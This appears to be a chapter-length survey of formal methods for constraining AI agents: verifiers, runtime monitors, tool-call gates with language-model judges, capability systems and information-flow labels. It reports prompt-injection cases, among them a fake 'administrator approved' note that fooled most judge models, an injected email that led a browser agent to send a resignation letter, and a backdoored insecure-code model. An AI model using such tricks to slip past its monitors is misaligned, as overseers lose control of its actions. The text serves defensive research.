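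Until 2019 the verifier rejected every program with a loop. It now accepts loops that it can follow to their end, but rejects a program if the analysis exceeds one million instructions. Some of the rejected programs are safe, and programmers have to simplify them or add checks that don't change the result.

The guarantee also depends on the verifier's own code. Although the verifier's design was sound, its code contained a mistake in how it calculated ranges. At a hacking contest in 2020, the security researcher Manfred Paul used that mistake to give an ordinary user account full control of the machine.

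A program can pass a correct verifier and still do harm. A two-instruction eBPF program can discard every incoming packet. It halts, reads no forbidden memory and passes the verifier, but it can cut the machine off from the network. LOOP programs cannot make payments, but only because the language has no payment instruction. If someone added one, every program would still halt, but a program could spend money from the account.

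The guarantee of halting is also easy to lose. LOOP programs can compute everything a Turing machine can if they are run repeatedly until some register reaches zero. Similarly, running a network of fixed depth in a loop can remove the limit on its sequential steps.

### What a monitor can enforce by stopping a program

A monitor can watch a program run and stop it just before it breaks a rule, so the program doesn't have to be judged in advance. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) shows that this method can enforce only safety properties. This is because the monitor has a record of the steps so far and the step the program is about to take, but no information about later steps or about what the program would have done on other inputs. A rule is a safety property if every run that breaks it does so at some finite point, after which nothing can undo the violation. "Never send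 this file" is a safety property because the file can't be unsent.

Schneider's example is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The monitor needs two states. It starts in "no file read", where it allows everything, and moves to "file read" when the program first reads a file. It then allows everything except sending, and ends the program if the program tries to send a message. An assistant under this rule could not send any email after opening a tax return, even an unrelated one confirming a dentist's appointment.

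The rule is this crude because a monitor cannot exactly enforce "no information from the file reaches the message". To do so, it would have to know what the message would have been if the file had been different, and it observes only one run. It can enforce a stricter rule that prevents the leak but also blocks some harmless messages.

"Every customer who pays receives the service" is not a safety property either, because at any finite point the service could still arrive. Adding a ten-second deadline makes it one, since once a customer has waited longer than that, nothing later can undo the violation. But the monitor cannot enforce the deadline, because time keeps passing after the program stops. If the limit were ten program steps instead, the monitor could end the run before the eleventh. Basin et al. (2012) refine Schneider's account by separating actions that a monitor can prevent from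 those it can only observe, such as the passing of time.

Schneider also assumes that the program cannot alter the monitor and that every relevant action passes through it. The second assumption takes work to satisfy, because a large system may have many ways to send a message, some of them obscure. For example, a rule about email would have missed the agent described earlier, which put a workbook on a public file host.

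### Static checks, monitors and rewriting

*Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) compares monitors with static checks and rewriters. A static check accepts or rejects a program before it runs, as the Linux verifier does. A rewriter changes the program before it runs, and must keep the behaviour of compliant programs equivalent to the original.

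| Method | A rule it can enforce | A rule it cannot enforce exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Static check | The program halts within 100 steps | The program never writes to the boot sector |
| Monitor | The program never writes to the boot sector | The program behaves as if a secret file did not exist |
| Rewriter | The program behaves as if a secret file did not exist | The program halts on at least one input |

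A static check can enforce exactly the decidable rules. Rules about a program's first 100 steps are decidable, because the program can read at most 100 input symbols in that time and a checker can try every possible sequence of that length. It is undecidable whether a program will ever write to the boot sector, the part of a disk that starts the computer. A monitor can still intervene when the program is about to write there, as with HaltHarm and the payment gate.

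To prevent a program from reacting to the secret file, a rewriter changes the program so that directory listings omit the file. A program that would have ignored the file behaves as before. The rewriter doesn't have to determine whether the program would have reacted, which is impossible in general. A designer can do the same for an agent by removing the file from what its tools return.

Hamlen and colleagues also correct the earlier theory, which had treated some rules as enforceable although a monitor would detect the violation too late. In their example, a service lends a resource to a program and cannot take it back. When the program announces that it has finished, the service lends the resource to another program. If the first program then uses it again, the monitor can detect the violation, but two programs already hold the resource. To prevent this, the monitor would have to determine,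 when the first program makes its announcement, whether that program will ever use the resource again, which is undecidable. Hamlen and colleagues conclude that a monitor can enforce a rule only if a rewriter could also enforce it and some procedure eventually detects every program that breaks it.

### Holding actions back

A monitor can enforce more policies if it can delay actions. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) studies monitors called edit automata, which can suppress a program's actions and insert their own. When a program tries to make a payment, an edit automaton can report the payment as complete but hold it, and then make it only if a confirmation arrives.

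An edit automaton can enforce the rule "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation", which is not a safety property. Ligatti and colleagues prove that edit automata can enforce any renewal property that allows a program to do nothing and that a procedure can check on finite runs. In a renewal property, an endless run is acceptable exactly when it keeps returning to points where everything so far is in order. For the payment rule, those are the points where no payment is awaiting confirmation.

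The method can fail when obligations overlap. Suppose each payment needs its own confirmation, and the program always makes a new payment before the previous one is confirmed. Even if every payment is eventually confirmed, at least one is always waiting, so a monitor that releases actions only when no confirmation is outstanding would hold them all forever. Ligatti and colleagues give the same example with files that a program opens and closes. A bank could release each payment when its own confirmation arrives, but this would change the order of actions, which their strictest definition of enforcement does not permit.

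More importantly, a monitor can simulate an action only if it can imitate the result. It cannot hold back an email, wait for the reply, and then decide whether to send it. Many of an agent's tool calls also have results that the monitor cannot imitate.

### The rules a gate can enforce

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) applies this theory to gates that check an agent's tool calls. The gate allows or blocks each proposed action based on a record of the actions already carried out and on the answers to certain yes-or-no questions, such as whether a recipient is on an approved list. The theorem assumes that these answers are correct. An action cannot be undone once the gate has allowed it. To enforce a rule, the gate must never let a violation through and never interfere with a sequence of actions that follows the rule.

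Ray proves that a gate can enforce a rule that permits at least one course of action if and only if the rule is a safety property and a procedure can determine whether any given finite sequence of actions is still acceptable. These conditions are sufficient because the gate can apply the procedure to the past actions plus the proposed one and block the proposed action if the resulting sequence would be unacceptable.

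For the other direction, suppose a rule is not a safety property. Then some endless sequence of actions breaks it even though every finite beginning of that sequence could still be continued into a compliant one. When the agent proposes the first action, the gate must allow it, because a compliant agent might have started in the same way. The same holds for every later action, so the gate allows the whole sequence, which breaks the rule. Letting the gate replace actions or decide at random doesn't help.

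The rule that every payment must eventually have a confirmation fails for this reason. If the gate blocks a proposed payment, it interferes with any agent that would have obtained the confirmation. If it allows the payment and no confirmation ever comes, the money has gone and the rule is broken. An edit automaton avoids this problem by holding the payment back, but Ray's gate has to decide at once. The owner could instead choose a safety property, such as "no payment without a prior confirmation" or "no new payment while an earlier one is unconfirmed", though the second still allows one payment that nobody ever confirms.

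Ray also gives a version of the theorem for gates with limited memory. These gates have a fixed set of states, a bounded number of stored values, and counters, including separate ones for each recipient. Such a gate can, for example, stop the assistant from sending any recipient more than $500 a day. It keeps a total for each recipient and day, starting at zero, and adds the proposed amount before deciding whether to allow the payment.

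| Proposed payment | Total before | Total if allowed | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, plumber, $200 | $0 | $200 | Allow |
| Monday, plumber, $250 | $200 | $450 | Allow |
| Monday, plumber, $100 | $450 | $550 | Block |
| Monday, electrician, $300 | $0 | $300 | Allow |
| Monday, plumber, $50 | $450 | $500 | Allow |
| Tuesday, plumber, $100 | $0 | $100 | Allow |

The blocked payment leaves the plumber's total at $450, so the later payment of $50 still fits. On Tuesday the plumber has a new counter, and the gate never has to reset the old one. The date must come from a trusted clock, because an agent that supplied its own date could claim a new day for every payment.

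Because the cap applies to each recipient separately, an agent could send $500 to each of ten strangers and lose $5,000 in a day without breaking it. Using a second counter to limit the day's total would prevent this.

### Checking the rules themselves

An owner who adds rules may want to check that they work as intended. A basic test is whether they can ever block anything, since a cap typed with too many zeros might not. Ray proves that no procedure can answer this for every set of rules if the rules may use two counters that can be increased, decreased, and tested for zero.

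The proof uses the fact that the halting problem is undecidable for Minsky machines, which are simple computers with a list of instructions and two counters. Each instruction either adds one to a counter, or tests whether a counter is zero and subtracts one if it is not. Ray turns any such machine into a policy that carries out one instruction each time the agent takes a certain action, and blocks the agent if the machine reaches its halt instruction. The policy can block something if and only if the machine halts. The gate can still enforce this policy, because it only has to carry out one instruction at a time.

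The question is decidable for simpler rules. Ray's decidable class includes spending caps, limits on the number of requests, and rules such as "send nothing after the user withdraws permission". Its counters can only go up, and each rule may compare a counter only with a fixed number. Once a total has passed a $500 cap, the size of the excess doesn't matter, so an analysis in whole dollars needs only the values 0 to 500 and one more for "over the cap". Recipients also have separate, identical counters, so if the rules can block a payment to anyone, they can do so in a history with a single recipient, and the analysis needs to follow only one.

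These simplifications put the problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows at most polynomially with the length of the input. The running time may still grow exponentially, though typical lists of caps are short.

Fairly natural changes take a policy outside this class. If a refund restores part of the plumber's allowance, the counter has to go down. The rule "total refunds may not exceed total sales" compares two counters that only go up. Ray points out that such comparisons can restore the power of decreasing counters, because the difference between two rising totals can fall. A gate can enforce both rules, but the owner can no longer rely on Ray's procedure to analyse them.

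### Rules that need a judgement

Ray's other example is a rule against emailing personal data to anyone outside an approved list. The gate can check the recipient against the list, but it has no exact test for whether a message contains personal data. For example, "the tall man at number 12 who has just started chemotherapy" identifies someone without giving a name. If a language model checks each message instead, the gate is only as reliable as that model.

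Such a judge typically gives each action a risk score, and the gate blocks everything at or above some threshold. Raising the threshold blocks fewer harmless actions but misses more violations. The information the judge has about each action limits how good this trade-off can be, so a judge with more information may do better. Even if a judge misses only 1% of violations, and does so independently, an attacker who makes 20 attempts has about an 18% chance of getting at least one through.

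Ray measured this trade-off on 60 tool calls, with thresholds chosen so that the judge should miss at most 10% of violations. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model missed 6.4% of violations and blocked 3% of harmless calls. The 3-billion-parameter version missed 6.9% and blocked 58%.

The thresholds came from conformal calibration, which needs a sample of known violations. For a miss rate of at most 5%, it ranks the n violations from lowest to highest score and sets the threshold at the score in position 0.05 × (n + 1), rounded down. With 19 violations, this is the lowest score. With fewer than 19, the position is zero, and the method guarantees the miss rate by blocking everything. This happened to all 23 judges that Ray tested on instructions from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. AgentDojo contains 35 violations, and Ray calibrated on half of them at a time, which is fewer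 than 19.

The guarantee holds on average and assumes that future violations resemble those in the sample, but attackers have an incentive to make theirs different. Ray added a short note to each of the 35 violations claiming that an administrator had already approved the action, and kept the threshold fixed. The share of missed violations rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of the 11 judges. For Google's Gemma 2 model with 9 billion parameters, it rose from 23% to 80%. The test detected no clear increase for the other three judges, including two Claude models. The note would not affect the $500 cap, because that rule does not depend on the message.

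Tests on a fixed list of actions also don't show how an agent responds when a gate blocks it. Ray gives an example of two agents that behave identically without a gate, so no amount of data from runs without one can distinguish them. After a blocked action, however, one stops safely and the other proposes a new violation.

Ray therefore also ran a small agent through 949 AgentDojo episodes with and without gates. Without a gate, 45 attacks succeeded. With a gate using the 3-billion-parameter judge, four did, but the gate blocked 78% of all tool calls, and the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 25% to 18%. In the 560 episodes set in an office workspace, no attack succeeded even without a gate, so blocking calls there only reduced the work done. A gate with the 7-billion-parameter judge and a higher threshold blocked 12% of calls and let 30 attacks through, a reduction that could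 be due to chance. In a separate comparison of 389 matched episodes, the stricter gate prevented 34 attacks that had succeeded without it, but five others succeeded only when the gate was present. Current agents are far more capable than this one, so the rates may not carry over, but the five new attacks show that a gate can make an agent's later behaviour worse.

The owner can avoid relying on a judge by choosing a stricter rule. "Never email anyone outside the approved list" prevents every leak that the personal-data rule was meant to prevent, and the gate can enforce it by looking up the address. But the assistant then couldn't reply to a new customer until someone added the customer to the list.

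## Proofs about authority: capability-secure languages

In a capability system, a program can use a file or a bank account only if it holds an unforgeable reference to it, called a capability. This limits which actions the program can request, whereas a gate checks each action an agent proposes against a rule.

Most operating systems work differently. They check whose account a program runs under and let it open any file that this person may open. This is called ambient authority, because the program has it without presenting anything. Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained* (2003), compare two Unix commands that copy a file:

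```
cp invoice.pdf copy.pdf
cat < invoice.pdf > copy.pdf
```

The program `cp` receives two file names as text and has to open the files itself. Since the user could have typed any file name, `cp` needs permission to open all of her files. In the other command, the user's shell opens the two files and passes them to `cat`, which needs no other access. Unix still gives `cat` all of the user's permissions.

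### The confused deputy

Ambient authority can cause damage even if every program works as its authors intended. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler and name a file for its debugging output. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory because it recorded usage statistics there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One customer named the billing file for the debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the records.

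The compiler had permission to change the billing file, but the customer did not. The compiler had some permissions from the customer who ran it and its own permission to write in its directory, but it could not specify which to use for a particular file. Hardy considers making the compiler check file names, but the directory contained other sensitive files, and some people could legitimately send output there. Tymshare's engineers added a system call for choosing between the two sets of permissions, but soon found applications that needed more than two.

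With capabilities, the compiler would hold a reference to the statistics file, and the customer would pass the compiler a reference to the output file. A customer without a reference to the billing file could not pass one to the compiler.

An email assistant that runs under its owner's account is in the same position as the compiler. Suppose a stranger sends an invoice and asks the assistant to save it as "taxes/return.pdf". If the assistant complies, the operating system checks the owner's permissions and allows the write, so the invoice replaces her tax return. If the tool that saves attachments held a reference only to an attachments folder, it would look up the name inside that folder and leave the tax return unchanged.

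### Four ways to obtain a reference

Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn proposed capabilities in 1966 for computers that run several people's programs at once. Miller (2006), in *Robust Composition*, develops their idea into a model for programming languages, with examples in a language called E. A program in this model consists of objects, which combine code with references to other objects. An object can affect another object only by sending it a message, and messages can contain references. Object X can come to hold a reference to object Y in only four ways:

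1. X already holds the reference when the system starts (initial conditions).
2. X creates Y (creation).
3. An object that holds a reference to Y creates X and gives it that reference (endowment).
4. An object that holds references to both X and Y sends X a message containing the reference to Y (introduction).

Many common languages break these rules. A C++ program can forge a reference by turning a number into a memory address. Two Java objects can communicate through a global variable even if neither holds a reference to the other. Joe-E, a restricted version of Java, prevents this by allowing global variables only if their contents can never change.

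Operating systems can use capabilities too. Hardy, who worked on the KeyKOS operating system, reports that capability-based systems were usually smaller than equivalent conventional ones because capabilities replaced many separate mechanisms. Capsicum adds a mode to FreeBSD in which a process can no longer open files by their global names and has to use references it already holds or receives. The seL4 kernel controls access to memory and communication through capabilities, and it has a machine-checked proof that its code meets its specification.

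### Working out what a script can reach

Suppose a model has written a script to pay the plumber. The system contains four objects, and an arrow means that one object holds a reference to another:

```
script ──> payer ──> account          tax folder
```

The payer is a small tool that makes payments from the account. The account and the tax folder hold no references.

At the start, the script holds a reference only to the payer. It can create new objects, but they begin with only the references that the script gives them. It cannot gain references by endowment, because it already exists. The only way left to gain one is introduction. The script can send the payer a reference to itself, and the payer could reply with a reference to the account, so the script may be able to reach it.

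The script can never reach the tax folder. The script, the payer, the account and everything they ever create form a group. Before any member of this group could get a reference to the tax folder, an object outside the group would have to pass one in. The tax folder is the only object outside the group, and it holds no references. This argument does not depend on the code of any of these objects, so it holds for every script that a model could write.

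In practice, another program has to start the script, and that program often holds references to everything. If it keeps references to both the script and the tax folder, it could pass the script a reference to the folder, and the graph alone no longer rules this out. The owner then has to rely on the starting program's code, which becomes part of the trusted base.

The graph also doesn't show what the script can do with the account. Suppose the payer's code sends the plumber at most $500 in total and never gives out its reference to the account. In Miller's terms, the script has no permission to use the account, but it has some authority over the account because it can cause payments. An owner who listed only the objects that hold references to the account would find the payer but miss the script.

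The exact authority of a script depends on what all the programs involved will do, which is generally impossible to calculate. Miller therefore recommends calculating a larger set that is certain to contain it. Using the graph alone treats every object as hostile, and in this example it gives the script full control of the account. Taking the payer's code into account gives a smaller set that still leaves nothing out:

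actual authority ⊆ bound from the graph and trusted code ⊆ bound from the graph alone.

The thesis defines these ideas informally, and Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues (2016), in *Permission and Authority Revisited*, propose formal definitions.

### Wrappers that limit or withdraw access

The payer is an example of attenuation, which means giving out a narrower version of some access. It might look like this:

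```
make_payer(account, plumber):
    left = 500
    enabled = true
    pay(amount):
        if enabled and 0 < amount <= left:
            left = left - amount
            account.transfer(plumber, amount)
    revoke():
        enabled = false
    return pay, revoke
```

The owner's program gives `pay` to the script and keeps `revoke`. If the script calls `pay(200)`, the plumber receives $200 and $300 remains. A call to `pay(400)` then does nothing. Once the owner's program calls `revoke()`, even `pay(100)` does nothing. The script cannot reset `left` or `enabled`, because it holds no reference to either.

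A caretaker is a wrapper that forwards messages until someone switches it off. Miller credits it to work by Redell in 1974. Some later papers still argued that capability systems cannot revoke access, but Miller explains that they considered only permissions. After the revocation, the script still holds its reference to `pay`, and it never held one to the account, so no permission has changed even though the script can no longer cause payments.

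A caretaker can fail if the object behind it returns references to other objects. Suppose the owner puts a caretaker around her mailbox, and the script fetches the latest message. If the mailbox returns a message object with a "reply" operation, the script can keep replying after the owner has revoked its access to the mailbox. A membrane prevents this by wrapping every reference that passes through it in either direction, and a single switch disables all the wrappers. Plain data passes through unwrapped, because nobody can take back what the script has already read.

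Wrappers also need care because a program that holds more than one may be able to spend more than any one of them allows. If the owner's program calls `make_payer` twice and gives the script both versions of `pay`, each version enforces only its own limit, so the script can send the plumber $1,000.

### When the spread of a right is undecidable

In the script example, a few lines of reasoning were enough to show which references could spread, but the same kind of question can be undecidable when the rules for changing permissions are more general.

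Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, represent permissions as a table with a row for each process and a column for each object, where processes also count as objects. Each cell lists the process's rights to the object. The designer writes commands that change the table. Each command checks that certain rights are present, then adds or deletes rights, or creates or destroys processes and objects. For example, one command might let the owner of a file give another process the right to read it. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman ask whether any sequence of commands can put a given right into a cell that did not contain it before.

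Harrison and colleagues prove that no procedure can answer this for all such systems, because the commands can imitate any Turing machine. Take the machine described earlier that moves along a row of strokes and adds one more at the end. Each cell of its tape becomes a process, and each process owns the next one, which keeps them in order. The rights that a process has to itself record what is in its cell. The right `q` marks the position of the machine's head, `end` marks the last cell so far, and `f` appears when the machine halts. Starting with two strokes, the run looks like this:

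| Command | Process 1 | Process 2 | Process 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | stroke, q | stroke, end | |
| Move right | stroke | stroke, end, q | |
| Move right, creating a cell | stroke | stroke | blank, end, q |
| Write a stroke, step left and halt | stroke | stroke, f | stroke, end |

For any machine, `f` enters the table if and only if the machine halts. A procedure that could always determine whether a right will spread would therefore solve the halting problem. For at least one fixed set of commands, no procedure can determine this for every starting table.

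The tape in this proof has to grow, so the commands must be able to create new processes. If they cannot create anything, the question is decidable but PSPACE-complete. It is also decidable if each command makes only one change to the table, but Harrison and colleagues consider such systems unrealistic. *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, by Tripunitara and Li, later corrected an error in the complexity proof for the single-change case.

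### The take-grant model

Also in 1976, Jones, Lipton and Snyder (1976), in *A Linear time algorithm for deciding security*, showed that the question becomes easy for a particular fixed set of rules. Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, sets them out. Programs and objects form a graph whose arrows carry rights, including two special ones called "take" and "grant". A program X can do four things:

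- If X has "take" over Y, X can copy any of Y's rights for itself.
- If X has "grant" over Y, X can give Y any right that X has.
- X can create a new program or object and have any rights over it.
- X can give up any of its rights.

X can obtain a right if some program already has it and a chain of "take" and "grant" rights links X to that program through other programs. In a graph that contains only programs, this is also the only way. The direction of the rights in the chain makes no difference. For example, suppose a filing program can read the tax folder and has "take" over the script, while the script has no rights over the filing program. If both cooperate, the script can still gain access to the folder:

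1. The script creates an object called "box" and has "take" and "grant" over it.
2. The filing program takes the "grant" right over the box from the script.
3. The filing program grants the box the right to read the tax folder.
4. The script takes that right from the box.

A computer can check for such a chain in time proportional to the size of the graph, even though the programs may keep creating objects forever. If the graph includes passive objects such as files, the chain must also meet conditions on the direction of some rights, but the test still takes linear time.

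Snyder also analyses theft, in which a program acquires a right without any holder granting it. A program can steal a right it lacks if and only if it can obtain "take" over one of the holders. In the example, nothing has any rights over the filing program, and the rules cannot create any. The script therefore cannot read the tax folder unless the filing program grants access.

| Rules for changing permissions | How hard it is to tell whether a right can spread |
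|---|---|
| Any commands the designer writes | Undecidable |
| Any commands that create nothing | PSPACE-complete |
| Graham–Denning scheme | Cubic time |
| Take-grant rules | Linear time |

The Graham–Denning scheme in the third row is an older design for systems in which users control access to what they own. Li and Tripunitara, in *On Safety in Discretionary Access Control*, give the cubic-time algorithm for it and call it a myth that the question is undecidable for such systems in general. Miller and Shapiro likewise complain that people often misread the 1976 theorem as proof that nobody can ever calculate how permissions will spread. The theorem applies when designers may write any commands they like. A designer who accepts the take-grant rules can check any configuration quickly, but gives up some commands, such as one that releases a right only after two managers have approved it.

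### Types that list capabilities

A compiler can enforce some limits on capabilities by checking a program before it runs. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does this for scripts written by AI agents, using capture checking, an experimental feature of the programming language Scala 3.

A type describes what kind of value an expression produces, such as a number or a piece of text. Capture checking adds a capture set, which lists the capabilities that the value might retain. If `f` is a capability for a file, a function that takes some text and writes it to that file has the type

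```
String ->{f} Unit
```

where `Unit` means that the function returns no useful result. A function of type `String -> String` has an empty capture set. It can turn one text into another but cannot write to a file or contact a server.

Capture sets also make it possible to lend a capability for a limited time. The paper's library has a function that opens a folder, passes a capability for it to a block of code, and ends the access when the block finishes. A script might try to keep the access for later by returning a function that uses it:

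```
val later = requestFileSystem("/invoices"): fs =>
  () => fs.access("march.txt").read()
later()
```

The compiler rejects this script because the inner function cannot leave the block. The function uses `fs`, so its capture set contains `fs`. But the block's return value needs a type that is valid outside the block, where `fs` does not exist, and no such type can mention `fs`. Putting the function in a list or storing it in an outside variable fails for the same reason. The script could return the text of `march.txt`, because text retains no capability.

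The compiler would reject the script even without its last line, though the smuggled function would then never run and would do no harm. Like the Linux kernel's verifier, the compiler avoids undecidability by rejecting some harmless programs.

Full Scala has features that would defeat these checks. An unchecked cast makes the compiler treat a value as having another type, so a script could relabel the function above as one with an empty capture set. Reflection lets a program find and call methods at run time, when the compiler can no longer check the calls. Odersky and colleagues therefore compile agents' scripts in a "safe mode" that bans unchecked casts, reflection, and annotations that switch off checks. Scripts may use global objects only if those objects are safely implemented. Exceptions may not contain capabilities, since an exception can carry a value out of a block.

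### Why the author of the code does not matter

A soundness proof for a type system covers every program the compiler accepts, no matter who wrote it. Like Bhattarai and Vu's theorem about gates, it therefore holds for any model weights, even if an attacker has manipulated the model.

Miller and Shapiro describe a similar arrangement for a customer who buys a calculator program from a manufacturer she does not trust. The manufacturer's code is only data and contains no references. The customer starts the program and supplies all its references herself, so it can reach only what she gives it. A script written by a model can run the same way, with the model as the manufacturer.

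*LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) extends this to programs that request missing code from a model while they are running. The new code can use only the variables and tools available at that point in the program, so these act as its permissions. The compiler checks all of the new code before any of it runs. In one example, the model's code subtracts 50 from a balance of 100 and then returns text where the program requires a number. The compiler rejects the code, so the balance stays at 100.

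### What capabilities leave open

These guarantees hold only if the compiler, runtime and libraries are correct. Programmers can mark a library module as safe even if it uses banned features internally, and the compiler relies on their judgement. The type system underlying capture checking has machine-checked soundness proofs, but Odersky and colleagues say safe mode still needs its own. TACIT, their implementation, can let scripts start approved external programs, whose behaviour the compiler does not check.

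Capabilities also can't stop a program from misusing access it has been given. If the owner gives a script a reference to her whole home folder, the script can pass every check and delete everything in it. Passwords are a different problem because they are data. A script that finds a password in an email can use it with any service it can contact, even though nobody gave it a capability for the account.

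A program can misuse even narrow capabilities. For example, a script that is allowed to reply to customers can quote them the wrong price. Rajani, Garg and Rezk prove in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that capabilities also do not prevent every confused-deputy attack. They count a program as free of such attacks if, for every protected location, the attacker either cannot influence the final value there or could have written that value directly.

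Capabilities stop attacks like the one on Hardy's compiler, in which the attacker has to point the deputy to the protected file. But a deputy often already holds the reference it needs. In one of the paper's examples, the deputy copies a value from a location the attacker can write to into one the attacker can't. In another, it writes 41 or 42 to a protected location, depending on a true-or-false value that the attacker sets. The attacker passes no reference in either case. Rajani and colleagues show that capabilities would prevent all such attacks if deputies never held references to protected locations, but they add that this restriction would make the language useless for almost all practical purposes.

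The resignation letter that OpenAI's browser agent sent to its user's chief executive resulted from an attack of this kind. The attacker had no access to the user's outbox, but text in an email influenced how the agent used its own access. To prevent this, a system has to track where the values it uses came from. Rajani and colleagues prove that such tracking stops every confused-deputy attack in their model, provided it also covers influence through the choice of which instructions run.

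## Proofs about influence: information-flow control

Suppose the owner lets her assistant read her tax return and also lets it email the plumber. Each action is harmless alone, but together they let the assistant tell the plumber what she earns. A gate that checks each action separately allows both. Schneider's rule against sending messages after reading a file stops the leak, but it also blocks harmless emails. To distinguish harmless emails from leaks, a system has to track which data influenced each email. Information-flow control does this by labelling data and restricting where labelled data, and anything computed from it, may go.

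### Labels and joins

Dorothy Denning gave labels their standard form in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976). Labels have an order, ⊑, where a ⊑ b means data labelled a may flow to a place labelled b. For secrecy, the simplest order is public ⊑ secret. Public data, such as a price list, may flow into a secret file, but secret data may not flow into a public file. Any two labels have a join, ⊔, which is the lowest label that both may flow to. A value computed from several inputs gets the join of their labels, so the sum of a public number and a secret number is secret. An order in which any two labels have a join and a greatest lower bound is called a lattice.

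For integrity the order is trusted ⊑ untrusted, because trusted data can do no damage in an untrusted place, while untrusted data should not reach a place that requires trust. A system can track both at once by giving each value a pair of labels and joining each part separately:

(secret, trusted) ⊔ (public, untrusted) = (secret, untrusted).

Labels can also list people. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which users A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another. Only B and C may read a text that draws on both. If the lists instead record who could have written each document, the join contains all four users, since any of them may have influenced the result.

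### Noninterference

Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined the guarantee that labels should provide in *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982). In a machine that takes commands from several users, one group of users does not interfere with another if, for every sequence of commands, deleting the first group's commands changes nothing that the second group can see.

For a program with variables, the same idea becomes a comparison of two runs. Write m₁ ≈ m₂ if two memories agree on every public variable, and let c(m) be the memory after program c has run from m. Then c satisfies noninterference if, for all m₁ and m₂ from which it finishes,

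m₁ ≈ m₂ ⇒ c(m₁) ≈ c(m₂).

If the owner's income were different and everything public stayed the same, all public results would be the same. The integrity guarantee replaces "public" with "trusted", so nothing an attacker writes in an email changes the trusted results.

Pérez-Acle's theorem means that no procedure can confirm confidentiality for every program that has it. A designer can still ensure confidentiality by accepting only programs that follow rules strong enough to imply it.

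### Rules for assignments and branches

Dennis Volpano, Geoffrey Smith and Cynthia Irvine published such rules, with a proof that they work, in *A Sound Type System for Secure Flow Analysis* (1996). In a common later notation, every variable has a fixed label, and an expression's label is the join of its variables' labels. A further label, pc (for "program counter"), starts as public and records what the program has revealed by reaching the current line.

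- **Assignment.** The program may contain `x = e` if pc ⊔ label(e) ⊑ label(x).
- **Branch.** The program may contain `if e then c1 else c2` if both c1 and c2 pass the check with pc raised to pc ⊔ label(e).

In the following program, `rich` is secret, `hint` is public, and the plumber may receive only public data. The program never copies `rich`, but the plumber still learns its value.

```
rich = income > 100000
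hint = false
if rich:
    hint = true
send(plumber, hint)
```

The first two lines pass. On line 3 the condition is secret, so pc becomes secret for line 4. The constant `true` is public, and the assignment rule therefore requires

secret ⊔ public ⊑ public,

which is false because the join is secret. The checker rejects the program at line 4. Labelling `hint` as secret would get line 4 through, but then line 5 would send a secret value to the plumber.

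The rules guarantee noninterference because they forbid assignments to public variables inside a branch on a secret condition, so those variables stay unchanged whichever way the branch goes. Outside such branches, public variables receive only values computed from public ones. Two runs that start with the same public values therefore keep them equal at every step. The rules also reject some harmless programs. If line 4 were `hint = false`, the program would reveal nothing, but the rules would still reject it.

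*SPA* (2026) applies the branch rule to plans that an agent writes before it acts. A verifier walks through the plan, raises pc inside each conditional, and rejects any tool call whose resulting label violates the destination's policy.

### Labels that rise as data arrives

Checking a plan before it runs requires already knowing the labels on its data. An assistant often learns who wrote a message only when it opens the mailbox, and it may decide what to do next after reading the message. Run-time systems therefore attach labels to the data and update them as the program runs.

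LIO, a Haskell library that Deian Stefan and colleagues presented in 2011, keeps one current label for the running computation. When the program reads a secret, the label rises to secret, and from then on the library blocks any write to a public place. The program can also hold a sealed secret value and pass it on unopened, which leaves the label unchanged.

A monitor that labels individual variables needs more care, because it sees only the branch the program takes. Suppose it raises a variable's label whenever the program assigns to it in a secret branch:

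```
a = true
b = true
if rich: a = false
if a: b = false
send(plumber, b)
```

If `rich` is true, `a` becomes false and secret. The program then skips the assignment to `b`, which remains true and public. If `rich` is false, `a` remains true and public, so `b` becomes false but stays public. In both cases the plumber receives the value of `rich`, and the monitor does not block it. J. S. Fenton described this kind of leak in 1974, and *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports it in the interpreter of CaMeL, a well-known system for protecting agents from prompt injection.

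The usual repair is to stop the program as soon as it tries to change a public variable inside a secret branch. This program would then stop on line 3 if `rich` is true and send `false` otherwise. The plumber can still learn something from receiving no message. Most proofs about information flow allow this leak, so they are called termination-insensitive.

### What a model call does to labels

None of these rules tells us how to label the output of a language model, because a model has no assignments or branches to inspect. Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026), in *GIF*, point out that any token in the input may influence any token of the output. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls the propagation of labels through models an open problem and falls back on the only safe assumption, that the output carries the labels of everything the model read:

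label(output) = label(input 1) ⊔ … ⊔ label(input n).

This rule is sound for any weights, because the output is computed from the inputs, the weights and some random draws. But it treats the weights as public and trusted. A model trained on the owner's private email could repeat parts of it even when none of its inputs are secret, and the model that Hubinger and colleagues trained to write insecure code needed no untrusted input to do so.

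The rule soon leaves the assistant with little freedom to act. Suppose the owner asks it to pay the plumber's invoice if she hasn't already, and to let the plumber know.

| Step | What enters the conversation | Label of that item | Label of the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The owner's request | public, trusted | public, trusted |
| 2 | The plumber's email with the invoice | public, untrusted | public, untrusted |
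| 3 | The owner's bank statement | secret, trusted | secret, untrusted |
| 4 | The model's request to pay $200 and email "Paid today" | secret, untrusted | secret, untrusted |

If payments require trusted data and emails to outsiders require public data, the system blocks both actions. If the owner then asks the assistant, in the same conversation, to wish her sister a happy birthday, the system blocks that message too. Researchers call this buildup of restrictions "label creep."

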